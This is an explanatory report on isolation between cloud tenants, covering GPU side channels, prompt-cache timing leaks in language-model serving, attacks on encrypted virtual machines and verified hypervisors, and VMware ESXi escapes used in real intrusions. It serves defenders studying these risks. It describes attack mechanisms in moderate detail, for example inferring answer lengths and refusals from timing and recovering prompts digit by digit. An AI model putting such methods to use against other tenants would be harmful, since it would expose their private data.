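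NVIDIA acknowledged the findings but said it did not consider them a security issue, because the leak is coarse-grained and untrusted tenants do not share NVLink, the fast connection between the chips. The researchers replied that the attack works without a shared physical link and that tenants can still affect each other through the driver. They seem to be right about this, since they measured both leaks between MIG instances and traced them to the counters and the driver.

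NVIDIA and the researchers both describe the leak as coarse-grained, which is fair for the results so far. The researchers suggest that an attacker with a page in the same 2 MB region as the victim's could estimate, to within 5%, how often the victim reads that region. But the region is 32,768 times as large as the 64-byte lines that a cache attack can distinguish.

The experiments put tenants in separate containers that shared one driver, the only way to offer MIG instances on this machine. Dividing the counters among instances would close the first leak but not the second. Virtual GPUs would give each tenant its own driver, but NVIDIA doesn't offer them on the GH200's type of processor, and the manager they share might cause its own delays.

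### Virtual machines that take turns

Time-sliced virtual GPUs (vGPUs) are vulnerable to timing attacks even though programs from different virtual machines never run on the GPU at the same moment, because the GPU doesn't empty the last-level TLB when it switches from one virtual machine to the next. Jin, Guo and Zhang used Prime+Probe on this TLB in *Exploiting TLBs in Virtualized GPUs for Cross-VM Side-Channel Attacks*. The attacker fills the TLB during its own turn, waits while the other virtual machine runs, and checks at its next turn which of its translations are gone.

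The main difficulty was getting enough memory. On the A10, a GPU that several clouds divide into vGPUs, the last-level TLB has 256 sets of 8 entries. With the large pages that computing programs normally get, each entry covers 32 MB of addresses. To fill every set, the attacker would need

256 × 8 × 32 MB = 65,536 MB

or 64 GB, but the whole card has only 24 GB. Programs that draw graphics get smaller pages, for which an entry covers 1 MB, so 2 GB is enough. The researchers therefore requested memory through a graphics interface and passed it to a computing program. A turn usually lasts about two milliseconds, and the attacker's work takes about a tenth of a millisecond.

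A second difficulty was that a victim drawing graphics uses nearly every set during its turn, so knowing that it used a set reveals little. The researchers went through each set's eight entries in reverse order, which let them estimate from the total time how many the victim had evicted. They also emptied the GPU's data cache each time, since differences there would have distorted the measurements.

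In the main test, the victim opened 100 popular websites in the Edge browser on a Windows virtual desktop. A classifier trained in one virtual machine identified the site visited in another with 91% accuracy. It recognised 44 of the sites every time and the two worst 45% of the time, sometimes confusing sites that belong to the same company. As with the language models, the attacker only had to choose among sites it already knew.

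The researchers also used the leak to cheat in the online game Counter-Strike 2, where players often hide and wait for an opponent. The game doesn't draw characters the player can't see, but it apparently does a little work to determine that they are hidden. An attacker who walked around behind a wall while monitoring the TLB could tell whether the victim was facing that spot. On each of four maps, the attacker could use this to identify the right hiding place from six candidates. Because the signal was weak, each measurement took five seconds.

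Microsoft, Alibaba, Tencent and Vultr rent out vGPUs. Jin and colleagues ran the attacks on their own server, which they configured like one of Microsoft's offerings. In public clouds, they checked only that the method of obtaining memory works. They assumed the attacker already shared a GPU with the victim. Other active tenants would presumably add noise.

NVIDIA decided that the leak was "not a bug" and allowed publication from 21 March 2025, adding that newer GPUs would isolate the TLB better. This is consistent with NVIDIA's isolation claim for these vGPUs, which covers memory and faults, since both kinds of isolation held. But the websites a person visits can reveal their illnesses or finances, and hospital staff who work on a virtual desktop would expect it to keep their browsing private. Emptying the TLB whenever the GPU switches tenants would presumably stop this attack and slow the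 GPU somewhat.

### Is a whole GPU enough?

The hospital could avoid all the leaks inside the GPU by renting a whole one, but it would still share the server, where GPUs exchange data with each other and with main memory.

One shared path is NVLink, which connects GPUs so they can work on one large problem. *NVBleed* (2025) showed that one program's traffic on these links delays another's. The researchers used this to build a covert channel between two GPUs that carried over 70,000 bits a second with 4.8% errors, or about 50,000 bits a second after accounting for the errors. They could also tell which of 18 applications was running, and they found leakage between virtual machines on Google's cloud. This suggests that whether untrusted tenants share NVLink depends on how the operator sets up the server. Nazaraliyev and colleagues point out that attacks that rely on contention for NVLink must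 saturate it, which gets harder as links get faster. The link inside a GH200 carries 900 gigabytes a second.

GPUs in the same server share its main memory, even if they have no direct link to each other. Song, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *A Footprint-Sensitive Cross-GPU Timing Channel Through the Shared Host Memory Subsystem*, showed that a program on one GPU can detect another GPU's transfers by timing reads from its own buffer in that memory. The reads and transfers pass through a memory controller, and the program's reads take longer when the controller is busy.

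The delay depended less on how much data the victim moved than on how many different pages it used. At 4 gigabytes a second, a victim that kept reusing a small region had almost no effect, while one that spread the same traffic over a large region delayed each read by about 80 nanoseconds. The researchers attribute this to the IOMMU, the unit that limits which memory a GPU can access. It keeps recent address translations in a small cache, and if the victim uses more pages than this cache covers, the IOMMU has to read its page tables from main memory through the same controller.

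To test the explanation, the researchers turned the IOMMU off. The signal disappeared, then came back when they turned it on again. This shows that the leak depends on the IOMMU but doesn't prove the exact mechanism, because turning it off may change other things about how data travels. Leaving the IOMMU off isn't a remedy, because a GPU could then write to all of the server's memory.

A sender could pass 20 bits a second to a cooperating receiver, with no errors in a 512-bit test message. At that rate, a 256-bit key would take about 13 seconds to send, and a gigabyte would take nearly 13 years.

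### Answer lengths and refusals

Song and colleagues then observed language models that kept part of their data in the server's memory because space on the GPU was limited. The attacker's reads slowed down while such a model was generating an answer and sped up when it stopped. The attacker could therefore rank answers by length from the duration of each slow period, with a rank correlation of 0.99 (1 would be a perfect order). This worked for models with 0.5 billion to 14 billion parameters.

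That figure comes from tests in which the researchers set the length of each answer and the attacker correctly separated one answer from the next. When the models decided when to stop, up to a limit of 256 tokens, the correlation was between 0.71 and 0.80. The attacker failed to separate the answers in three of nine runs with the three larger models. If requests came within a second of each other, their slow periods merged.

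The duration can also reveal a refusal, because a one-sentence refusal finishes much sooner than an answer of several paragraphs. The attacker can then infer that somebody asked for something the model treats as off limits. In a test on 44 prompts with the smallest model, the attacker distinguished refusals from answers with 95.5% accuracy, averaged over the two kinds. For a 14-billion-parameter model, the accuracy was 65% in one run and 82% in another, and a third run failed. The method was unreliable for Llama-3.1-8B and useless for Mistral-7B, which seldom refused and wrote long responses even to forbidden requests.

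The attack failed on a standard production setup. The researchers ran vLLM, a widely used program for serving models, with LMCache, which stores intermediate results in the server's memory. They tried four configurations, including one with 48 simultaneous requests and data transfers peaking at 8.47 gigabytes a second, but the attacker could not tell whether the model was active any better than by guessing. The attack probably failed because LMCache sends data in bursts of about 16 milliseconds with long gaps between them. But the clearest leaks were on a different server, so the comparison doesn't prove this.

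Song and colleagues estimate from other tests that the victim must send at least about 2 gigabytes a second to main memory, averaged over time, for anything to leak. Reading from main memory had little effect. The memory must also already be busy, but the attacker can create the traffic needed. A hospital whose model fits in its GPU's memory is therefore at little risk from this attack.

The operator can remove nearly all of the signal by keeping tenants on separate memory controllers. On a server with two processors, each with its own controller, a victim on the attacker's controller delayed the attacker's reads by 336 nanoseconds, while a victim on the other controller delayed them by 0.3 nanoseconds. The researchers showed that the leak crosses containers and user accounts, but they didn't test separate virtual machines. Those would presumably not help much, because they can still share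 a memory controller.

### What leaks and what hasn't been shown to leak

| Attack | What the tenants share | What the attacker inferred | Main condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | last-level TLB, across MIG instances | which of 6 machine-learning frameworks | Ampere generation |
| Gu and colleagues | effects of memory barriers, across MIG instances | which of 20 models; length of answers | Hopper generation; single prompts for lengths |
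| Nazaraliyev and colleagues | counters and driver, across MIG instances | which of 20 models; number of tokens; which of 25 processor benchmarks | GH200; single prompts for token counts |
| Jin and colleagues | last-level TLB, across virtual machines | which of 100 websites; a player's hiding place | time-sliced vGPU |
| Song and colleagues | host memory controller, across whole GPUs | length of answers; refusals | steady transfers to main memory |

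No attacker in these five studies recovered the text of a prompt or an answer, a model's weights or an encryption key from a victim that wasn't cooperating. The covert channels could carry any of these, but only if the neighbour already had a program running inside the hospital's instance. The Rowhammer attacks on GPU memory did read weights and keys, by changing page tables.

The length of an answer can still be sensitive. Suppose the hospital's model reads scans and writes "no finding" for healthy patients and a paragraph for the others. A neighbour who can measure the length of each answer then knows the result, and if they also know when a particular patient had an appointment, they may be able to work out whose result it is. The hospital could prevent this by having the model write reports of equal length, or make it harder by processing many scans in one batch.

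### Prompt caches

The software that serves language models can leak the text of prompts, even to an attacker who runs no code on the GPU. During prefill, a model computes intermediate results for each token of the prompt. Many prompts begin with the same text, such as a long set of instructions, so serving software often keeps these results. It reuses them when a new prompt starts the same way, which lets the model begin its answer sooner.

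If different customers share this cache, one of them can test a guess about another's prompt by sending it and timing the first word of the response. If the response starts quickly, somebody has recently sent the same text. For example, if the hospital's prompts all begin with a standard form followed by a patient's name, a neighbour who knows the form can send it with one name after another. Each guess also enters the cache, so the neighbour can't repeat a measurement to reduce noise.

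*Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs* (2025) tested commercial services for this effect by comparing response times for repeated and new prompts. It found caches shared between customers at seven providers, including OpenAI. Several providers changed their systems after learning of the results.

In *I Know What You Asked* (2025), Wu and colleagues reconstructed prompts piece by piece. The serving software they attacked prioritized requests that matched more of the cached text, so the attacker sent several possible continuations at once and learned from the order of the replies which one was right. A six-digit patient number has a million possible values, but an attacker who can confirm one digit at a time needs at most 60 guesses. In practice, the software works with tokens, which may contain several digits, and some caches only store longer blocks of text, so an attacker may need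 many more guesses.

Song and colleagues describe a related attack, SpliceLeak, on systems that look up documents and add them to the prompt. These systems may reuse stored results for text in the middle of a prompt as well as at the start. SpliceLeak also recovered private prompts by measuring how long the system took to produce its first word.

Providers can stop these leaks between customers by giving each customer a separate cache, but they then have to compute the same results more than once. Sharing a cache among the hospital's own staff would keep most of the benefit, since their prompts are the most likely to begin the same way, but one employee could still test guesses about what another had asked.

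## Can encrypted memory or mathematical proof guarantee isolation?

The hospital has had to trust its provider's hypervisor, which can normally read all of a guest's memory. A trusted execution environment is meant to remove that need by using hardware to encrypt or shield the protected software's memory, even from the server's operator. Another approach is to leave the hypervisor in control and prove mathematically that its code follows the specified rules.

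### What the hardware encrypts

Intel's SGX, an early trusted execution environment, protects part of a program, called an enclave. AMD's SEV-SNP and Intel's TDX protect a whole virtual machine, so the hospital can run its usual operating system and database inside one. *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), an introduction to AMD's design, explains that the hypervisor still schedules a protected guest and handles its input and output. But the hypervisor never has the encryption keys, so it can't read the guest's memory, and hardware checks should prevent it from changing that memory unnoticed.

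The processor encrypts data on its way to DRAM and decrypts it on the way back. Encryption alone doesn't stop a hostile hypervisor from replacing a page with an older copy or making a guest's address lead to the wrong page. Shen and Qin (2026), in *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, describe how AMD added protection in stages. The original SEV encrypted memory, and SEV-ES also encrypted the guest's registers at each exit. SEV-SNP added a table that records who owns each physical page, and the hardware checks it. A small separate processor on the chip, the AMD Secure Processor, manages the keys and sets up each protected guest.

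NVIDIA's Hopper and Blackwell GPUs have a confidential mode for such guests. The guest's driver and the GPU agree on keys and encrypt the data they exchange, because it passes through parts of the server that the host controls. Hopper doesn't encrypt its own memory. That memory is in the same package as the GPU chip, where it is hard to tap, and the GPU blocks the host from reading it. Blackwell can also encrypt traffic between GPUs over NVLink.

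Encryption helps most against a neighbour who has escaped their virtual machine and taken over the host, because they still find only ciphertext in the hospital's memory. Encryption also makes Rowhammer harder to aim, since one flipped bit of ciphertext turns a whole 16-byte block into unpredictable data when decrypted. But the data is unencrypted inside the processor's caches, so cache timing attacks still work.

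### What attestation proves

A dishonest provider could run the hospital's software in an ordinary virtual machine and claim that the hardware protects it. Attestation, a signed statement from the hardware about what it is and which software it runs, is supposed to prevent this. Under SEV-SNP it works as follows:

1. While the guest is being set up, the Secure Processor computes a fingerprint of its initial memory.
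2. The guest requests a report. The Secure Processor puts the fingerprint, the guest's configuration and the firmware versions into it, and signs it with a key unique to the chip.
3. The hospital checks the signature against AMD's certificates and the fingerprint against the one it expects. Only then does it send the guest the key to the patient records.

A confidential GPU signs its own report, which the hospital should also check. The reports identify the hardware and the starting software, but they don't prove that either is free of flaws. They also don't show whether somebody has attached equipment to the memory.

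Old firmware needs special care because attackers may know how to break into it. AMD therefore makes the signing key depend on the firmware's security version, v, a number from 0 to 255. The chip holds a secret root seed and applies a one-way function, called a hash, to it repeatedly:

seed for version v = Hash^(255 − v)(root seed)

The chip hashes the root seed 230 times for version 25 and 235 times for version 20, so version 25 can compute version 20's seed with five more hashes. An attacker who breaks into version 20 would have to reverse five hashes to sign as version 25, and nobody knows how to do that. The real scheme repeats this for several layers of firmware. It depends entirely on keeping the root seed secret, since anyone who has it can sign as every version.

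### When the operator is the attacker

According to AMD's technical paper, SEV-SNP doesn't promise to stop cache attacks such as Prime+Probe, tracking a guest by the pages it uses, or tampering with traffic to and from the memory chips while the machine runs. AMD also doesn't promise that the hypervisor will run the guest at all, so the operator can still cut the hospital off from its data.

These exceptions matter more if the operator is hostile. The neighbour had to find the hospital's server and cope with noise from other tenants, but the operator decides where the hospital's guest runs, can remove all other tenants, and can pause the guest at any moment. The operator can also turn off core scheduling and cache flushing, which protect tenants only from each other.

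*Lost in the Pages* (2025) uses this position to recover programs in WebAssembly, a portable code format, from a guest protected by SEV-SNP. The hypervisor can't read the guest's pages, but it still controls the second layer of page tables. If it marks a page as absent, the guest faults on its next access to that page. The hypervisor records the page, restores it and lets the guest continue. Repeating this reveals the order in which the guest uses its pages. The attack assumes that the operator knows which standard software runs the WebAssembly code and that nobody has disguised it.

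### Tapping the memory bus

In 2025, three groups of attacks showed that an operator with physical access to a server can attack its encrypted memory at little cost. All used an interposer, a small circuit board that goes between a memory module and its slot.

Attackers can exploit deterministic memory encryption in server processors. The same data at the same address under the same key always produces the same ciphertext, so an observer can see when a value repeats. Suppose a constant-time program has to keep or replace a number depending on a secret bit. It always writes either the old number or the new one to the same address to hide the choice. Someone who records the ciphertext can see whether it changed and thus learn the bit. The Hacker News (2025) reports that this breaks encryption code that is safe against ordinary timing attacks.

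WireTap, by researchers at Georgia Tech and Purdue University, recorded DDR4 memory traffic. According to Intel, the researchers built a dictionary matching ciphertexts to plaintexts, which is feasible when the data can take only a few values. They used it to extract the key with which an SGX machine signs attestations. TEE.fail extended the method to DDR5, and so to TDX and the newest version of SEV-SNP. AMD had hidden the ciphertext from the hypervisor in that version, but this doesn't stop an attacker who reads it directly from the memory bus.

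Battering RAM, by researchers at KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham, used an interposer that redirected data instead of just recording it. The interposer behaved normally during startup, when the processor checks its memory, and later made two addresses lead to the same location. SGX on these servers uses one key for all enclaves, so the attackers could copy a victim's ciphertext into their own enclave and have the processor decrypt it. SEV-SNP prevents this by giving each guest its own key, but the attackers could still replay old ciphertext to defeat attestation.

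| Attack | Equipment | What the interposer does | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM | under €50 | redirects memory accesses | read and changed SGX memory; broke SEV-SNP attestation |
| WireTap | under $1,000 | records traffic | extracted an SGX attestation key |
| TEE.fail | under $1,000 | records traffic | extracted keys from TDX and SEV-SNP guests, and attestation keys |
| DDRop (2026) | under $200 | drops writes | made TDX, SGX and SEV-SNP machines use outdated data |

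Researchers had earlier put the cost of recording equipment at about $170,000. The attacker usually also needs control of the server's software, which a hostile operator has. SecurityWeek lists other people who might get brief physical access to a server, including data-centre technicians, police and anyone who handles memory modules before delivery.

TEE.fail also affected GPUs. According to The Hacker News (2025), the researchers used stolen attestation keys to run AI programs without any protection while passing the checks for NVIDIA's confidential computing. The keys came from the CPU, whose report a customer relies on to know that a protected guest is controlling the GPU. A forged CPU report removes that assurance even if the GPU's report is genuine.

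An attacker could take apart a server of their own, steal its key, and use that key to vouch for an unprotected server elsewhere. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a post on a forum for Ethereum researchers, describes a forged TDX report that passed at Intel's highest trust level even though it contained nonsensical fingerprints. Guards at the provider's data centre therefore help the hospital only if it also checks that the report comes from one of that provider's chips. SEV-SNP lets a cloud provider install its own signing keys for this purpose. Networks that let anyone contribute a machine have no trusted data centre to rely on.

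### Is physical access a fair exception?

In *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025), AMD announced that it planned no fix because physical attacks were out of scope. Intel likewise kept to its earlier position, in *TEE.fail* (2025), that its memory encryption doesn't cover such attacks. Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) objects that physical access is exactly what secure enclaves are supposed to withstand.

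The vendors had published the exception before the attacks, so they didn't break a written promise. But customers buy this protection so they can stop trusting the operator, who owns the building. Because of the exception, the hospital must still trust anyone who can physically reach the server, though it no longer has to trust every administrator who can log in. That is an improvement, since far more people can attack a server through software than can open it, but a smaller one than "even the cloud provider can't see your data" suggests.

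A complete repair would need new hardware. If the processor mixed a new number into each encryption, equal values would no longer look equal once encrypted. To detect old data, it would also need to check that every read returns the latest value written. The first version of SGX did this for a small region of memory. The Hacker News' *Confidential Computing* explains that today's designs omit the check so that they can cover the large memory of a cloud server. DDRop exploits this by discarding a write, so that the processor reads the previous ciphertext as if it were current.

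### Attacks that need only software

The vendors do promise protection against a hostile hypervisor, but in 2026 researchers repeatedly defeated that protection on AMD processors. Several attacks misused the Infinity Fabric, the network that connects the parts of the chip. SEV-SNP treats the host as untrusted, but the host's start-up software still configures some of this network's routes. In *FABRICKED*, Schlüter, Wech and Shinde (2026) redirected traffic so that the Secure Processor completed its set-up without putting the protection in place. They could then read and write a guest's memory and forge its attestation. Tom's Hardware reports that the attack succeeded every time and needed no physical access.

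In *BREAKFAST*, Giersfeld, Schlüter and Shinde (2026) found that a hypervisor could move the addresses of devices inside the chip, which redirected the Secure Processor's own memory accesses. They used this to make the Secure Processor write attacker-chosen values. The ownership table can't help much here, because the Secure Processor is the component allowed to manage it.

StackWarp, announced in January 2026, attacked the processor cores instead. A hostile host could shift the guest's stack pointer, the register that marks where a program keeps its working data and return addresses. The guest then continued from a wrong address, which let the attacker run code inside it without decrypting its memory.

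Shen and Qin attacked the root seed on Milan, the first generation of AMD server chips with SEV-SNP. The chip's permanent start-up code has a flaw in how it decrypts firmware, which AMD announced in 2021. With an outdated firmware version installed, Shen and Qin used this flaw to run their own code on the Secure Processor. The hash chain is designed to survive this. But AMD stores permanent values, including the seed, in fuses, which are tiny links that can be burned once. It had blocked software from reading the sensitive fuses but had not properly blocked it from burning more. Shen and Qin burned in their own public key, so the chip accepted malicious firmware with a high version number. They also found a way to recover the seed bit by bit through a side channel. An attacker with the seed can produce valid reports for any firmware version, including versions released after the theft.

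Most of these flaws can be repaired, but not quickly. In November 2026 researchers announced two more attacks, Mior and Skyfall, that let a hostile host read protected guests. AMD had listed fixes dated August, but didn't plan to give server makers the complete firmware for Mior until December. The hospital's provider would then have to install the fix, and in this scenario the provider is the attacker. Attestation should reveal that the fix is missing, but a provider using Mior can forge the report, so until the fix is installed the hospital can't rely on the report to find out whether its provider has used the attack.

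All the software attacks described here target AMD processors, and two come from the same group in Zurich. This may reflect researchers' choice of targets more than any advantage of Intel's processors.

### What the seL4 proofs cover

Formal verification tries to show that the hypervisor or kernel is correct, instead of assuming that it is hostile. Developers specify precisely what the code should do, then prove that it does so for every possible input. A program checks each step of the proof.

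The best-known example is seL4, a microkernel (a very small kernel that leaves drivers and file systems to ordinary programs). In 2009 its developers proved that its C code matches its specification, which rules out buffer overflows like VENOM's. They later proved that, in a suitable configuration, programs can't use stored data such as memory or registers to pass information to each other without permission.

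That second proof uses a property called noninterference. If ~ means that an observer can't tell two states of the machine apart, the developers must show, for every step the system can take, that

if s ~ t, then step(s) ~ step(t)

Amazon Science's *EC2’s formally verified “isolation engine” provides mathematical assurance of virtual-machine isolation* illustrates this with two machines that each have a public and a private register. Their public registers start out equal and their private ones differ, so an observer who sees only the public registers can't tell the machines apart. If a program then sets the public register to 1 on just one machine because of its private value, the observer can distinguish them, which means information has leaked and the proof fails.

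Now suppose the program does the same thing on both machines but takes longer on one. The public registers still match, so the proof succeeds if its model has no clock or caches. A real observer with a clock could tell the machines apart. *Proving the Absence of Microarchitectural Timing Channels* (2023) confirms that the seL4 proofs ruled out channels through stored data and that no such proof existed for timing channels.

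### Time protection

An operating system can try to remove timing channels by never letting two tenants affect the same part of the microarchitecture. *Time Protection* (2018), by Ge and colleagues, proposed this for seL4 and presented a prototype. The kernel partitions the shared caches with page colouring and flushes whatever it can't partition when it switches between tenants.

All programs normally run the same copy of the kernel's code, which makes attacks like Flush+Reload possible, so the prototype gives each tenant a separate copy in memory of its own colour. The flush can also leak information, because the processor must first write changed cache lines back to memory. The flush takes longer when a tenant has changed more lines, so the next tenant could read a message from its own starting time. *Can We Prove Time Protection?* (2019) explains the solution, which is to start the next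 tenant only after a fixed delay long enough for the slowest flush.

Ge and colleagues report that the prototype closed all the channels they studied, with little or no slowdown. But x86 processors lacked suitable flush instructions for some of their internal state, so the operating system couldn't flush it. The 2023 paper describes the remaining hardware channels as "a degree of vulnerability".

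With suitable hardware, developers can reason about timing without knowing how many cycles each access takes. If a tenant's timing depends only on state that belongs to that tenant or that the system has reset, another tenant can't affect it. The 2023 paper uses this to turn questions about time into questions about stored state, which seL4's existing methods can handle.

Gernot Heiser (2021), one of seL4's leaders, wrote on the project's mailing list that the chip's designers would have to show that every register either belongs to the documented state or returns to a fixed value when the system flushes. He thought that shared parts that store nothing, such as a busy connection, were harder to deal with but could serve only for deliberate leaks, not as side channels. Later attacks are evidence that such parts can also serve as side channels. NVBleed identified other tenants' applications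 from delays on a shared link, and Song and colleagues inferred the lengths of a model's answers from a busy memory controller. Flushing cannot prevent leaks between two tenants who use a connection at the same time.

### Contracts for what a processor may leak

Both the programmer and the operating system depend on the chip's maker to disclose what the hardware leaks. Marinas (2020) approached this problem at Arm in *A Formal Model of Cache Speculation Side-Channels*, asking whether a processor's specification guarantees security for all possible code, even during speculative execution.

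Guarnieri and colleagues gave the idea a general form in 2021 with hardware-software contracts. A contract defines, for each program, a list of everything the processor may reveal while running it. Take two runs of a program that differ only in their secrets. A processor satisfies the contract if

equal lists under the contract ⇒ equal observations for the attacker

A strict contract might list only the instructions the program actually executes and the addresses it uses. Constant-time code produces the same list for every secret, so on a processor that satisfies this contract, the attacker learns nothing about the secret. A processor vulnerable to Spectre doesn't satisfy it, but may satisfy a weaker contract that also lists the addresses used after wrong guesses. The programmer then has to keep secrets out of those addresses too.

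The manufacturer then has to show that the chip satisfies the contract, and programmers only have to check their code against it. Kocher and colleagues had asked for specifications like this after Spectre. Intel and Arm now publish partial versions, such as lists of instructions whose duration doesn't depend on their data, but these cover much less than a full contract for a commercial server chip would. A contract can also permit serious leaks, so the hospital would still need to check what it allows.

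### What Amazon has verified

In December 2025 Amazon announced the Nitro Isolation Engine, a part of its hypervisor for servers with Amazon's Graviton5 processors. The engine's only function is to keep guests apart. The rest of the hypervisor still determines which guests to create and when to run them, but it no longer has access to their memory or registers and must call the engine for any operation on them.

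Amazon's engineers wrote the engine in a simple subset of Rust and checked about 330,000 lines of models and proofs with Isabelle/HOL, a proof assistant. One specification covers a request from a guest's virtual processor to switch itself on. The processor must already be on to make the request, so the engine has to return a particular error and change nothing else.

Saidi's *AWS Nitro Isolation Engine* reports proofs that the engine keeps guests' data confidential and unaltered, matches its specification, and has no runtime or memory errors. Such a proof could have caught Xen's page table shortcut.

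The proofs cover less than the announcements suggest. Mulligan (2025), in *Nitro Isolation Engine*, wrote that Amazon had proved the engine correct "for all operations". According to a later summary by Chong, Dockins and colleagues, the proofs covered only the main requests for managing virtual machines, some smaller ones, and part of the handling of memory faults. They did not yet cover the virtual interrupt controller or the management of PCI devices, the usual way to attach a GPU or network card. Customers can't yet check the proofs themselves, although Amazon plans to let third parties inspect them.

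Saidi calls Nitro the first formally verified cloud hypervisor. Columbia Engineering's *SeKVM* had made a similar claim for an earlier verified version of KVM. Amazon Science's wording is therefore safer: Nitro's is the first in a commercial cloud.

Amazon doesn't list timing among the proved properties. It still relies on giving tenants their own cores to defend against side channels, and each Graviton core runs only one thread. This doesn't protect the last-level cache, which some guests share. The proved properties also don't guarantee a guest any processor time, because scheduling happens outside the engine.

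| What goes wrong | Confidential virtual machine | Verified isolation code |
|---|---|---|
| Flaw in the hypervisor's software | guest's memory stays encrypted | ruled out in the code that the proof covers |
| Cache timing | outside the promise | outside the usual proofs |
| Transient execution | depends on the chip and its patches | outside the usual proofs |
| Rowhammer | harder to aim, but can still corrupt data | the proof assumes that memory keeps its contents |
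| Interposer on the memory bus | outside the promise | the proof assumes normal hardware |

### Does a proof tell us about the real machine?

A proof holds only for the machine model it assumes. Saidi states that Amazon's proofs assume a correct Rust compiler and correct hardware. L1TF and Rowhammer violate the second assumption without changing the verified code. The seL4 developers had to add a Meltdown defence to their x86 version even though the kernel already followed its specification. If a sales page advertises "mathematically proven" isolation and omits the assumptions, the hospital could easily conclude that these attacks are impossible.

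Defenders of formal methods can reply that every security claim has assumptions, and that a proof at least requires stating them, which shows people where to start looking for the remaining flaws. There is good evidence for this. Time protection requires a way to partition or flush every shared structure, and Ge and colleagues tested processors against that requirement and found which operations x86 was missing. AMD's version scheme also has a clear assumption, that nobody can obtain the root seed, and Shen and Qin attacked that assumption.

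The reply is weaker when the assumption is only that the hardware is correct. That covers the entire chip, most of which the manufacturer keeps secret, so an outsider doesn't know where to look. Before researchers discovered the shared counters behind the leak between MIG instances on a GH200, nobody outside NVIDIA could have included them in a list of assumptions. Contracts and Heiser's test for registers are more useful because they turn the assumption into something engineers can check. Researchers have checked the circuits of small processors this way, but only the manufacturer of a commercial GPU has the design needed to check it.

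## Have attackers used these flaws outside the laboratory?

Attackers have used hypervisor flaws in real intrusions. For Spectre, the only public evidence is working exploit code that hackers shared, and there is even less for the other hardware attacks.

| Kind of flaw | Known use against real victims | Exploit code outside research |
|---|---|---|
| Hypervisor software | yes, including VMware ESXi | a toolkit found during an intrusion in 2025 |
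| Spectre | none confirmed | a commercial testing tool and pirated copies |
| Meltdown | none confirmed | harmless variants of researchers' demonstrations |
| Cache timing, Rowhammer | no well-known case | no well-known example |

### Three flaws in VMware ESXi

On 4 March 2025 Broadcom, which owns VMware, announced three flaws in its products. Broadcom's *VMSA-2025-0004* (2025) states for each one that the company had information suggesting that attackers had already exploited it. ESXi runs a separate monitor called VMX on the host for each virtual machine and confines it in a sandbox, so an attacker needs several steps to get out:

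1. CVE-2025-22226 lets a guest read part of VMX's memory. This can reveal the randomised locations of VMX's code and data.
2. CVE-2025-22224 is a gap between checking a value and using it. A guest can exploit it to make VMX write outside the intended memory, and then run its own code inside VMX.
3. CVE-2025-22225 lets code inside VMX write to the host's kernel and so leave the sandbox.

An attacker first needs administrator rights in the guest. Broadcom offered patches but no workaround. On the same day, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, CISA (2025), added all three flaws to its list of exploited vulnerabilities, citing evidence of active exploitation. Federal civilian agencies had until 25 March to install the patches, according to the news site The Record. Broadcom didn't say who the attackers or victims were.

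*The Great VM Escape*, published by the security company Huntress in January 2026, gives a much fuller account of one attack. In December 2025, attackers very probably got into a company's network through its VPN, the service that lets staff connect from outside. They used a stolen administrator account to reach the servers that manage the company's user accounts, and on one of these they launched a toolkit for escaping from ESXi. About 20 minutes later they cut that machine off from outside networks and began collecting files to steal. Huntress stopped the intrusion, which it thinks could have ended in a ransomware attack, in which criminals lock a victim's data and demand payment.

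Based on the toolkit's behaviour, Huntress has moderate confidence that it used the three flaws Broadcom had announced. The toolkit contained memory locations for 155 builds of ESXi, from version 5.1 to 8.0. It installed a backdoor on the host. The backdoor communicated with guests without using the network, so firewalls and network monitors couldn't detect the traffic. The toolkit also restored the settings it had changed.

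Folder names left in the files suggest how old the toolkit is. A component that only handles communication with the backdoor came from a folder dated 2 November 2023. The exploit itself came from a folder dated 19 February 2024, just over a year before Broadcom's announcement. These dates are easy to fake and may record when a project began, so they don't prove that the exploit worked by February 2024. The exploit's folder has a Chinese name meaning "All version escape - delivery", while the instructions are in English. Huntress suspects a well-resourced developer in a Chinese-speaking region, who may have intended to sell the toolkit.

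In February 2026 CISA marked CVE-2025-22225 as used in ransomware campaigns. Help Net Security's *CISA confirms exploitation of VMware ESXi flaw by ransomware attackers* notes that the other two flaws remained marked "unknown", despite public reports linking all three to ransomware. CVE-2025-22225 works only from inside VMX, so the criminals presumably combined it with another flaw. SecurityWeek cites a count of more than 30,000 internet-facing ESXi systems that might still have been vulnerable to CVE-2025-22224 on 8 January 2026, ten months after the patch.

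In the Huntress case, the virtual machines apparently all belonged to one company, so it isn't an example of one cloud customer attacking another. But flaws like these would be at least as useful to the hospital's neighbour, which already has administrator rights in its own guest and so doesn't need to steal an account.

### Spectre code in circulation

Soon after researchers announced Spectre and Meltdown in January 2018, security companies noticed a rise in related files on VirusTotal, a website that scans uploaded files with many antivirus programs. The Record's *First Fully Weaponized Spectre Exploit Discovered Online* reports that these were harmless variants of the researchers' demonstrations, and that nobody found evidence of real attacks.

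In February 2021 somebody uploaded working Spectre exploits for Linux and Windows to VirusTotal. The security researcher Julien Voisin examined the Linux version. In *Spectre exploits in the "wild"* (2021), he reported that on a vulnerable test system the exploit took a couple of minutes to read the file of users' password hashes, the scrambled values Linux uses to check passwords. No antivirus program on VirusTotal had flagged the exploit before he wrote about it.

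The Record traced the code to CANVAS, a product that the company Immunity sold to professionals who test clients' defences by attacking them. Immunity offered customers a Spectre exploit as early as February 2018. Pirated copies of CANVAS had circulated in private chat groups since at least October 2020, so criminals could have obtained the exploit. The Record found no evidence that anyone used it in an attack, and a professional tester may have uploaded the code.

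The exploit would have failed on many machines anyway. It apparently relied on a piece of kernel code that Linux developers had fixed in 2018, and it stopped running if it detected a processor feature that keeps the kernel from accessing ordinary programs' memory. Many devices remained unpatched, however, and SecurityWeek suggested this was partly because the patches slowed them down and partly because real attacks seemed unlikely.

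There seems to be no confirmed public case of a criminal or spy using cache timing or Rowhammer. The cache attack on Google Cloud Run, L1TF Reloaded and the Rowhammer attacks on NVIDIA's cards were all experiments in which researchers attacked their own programs.

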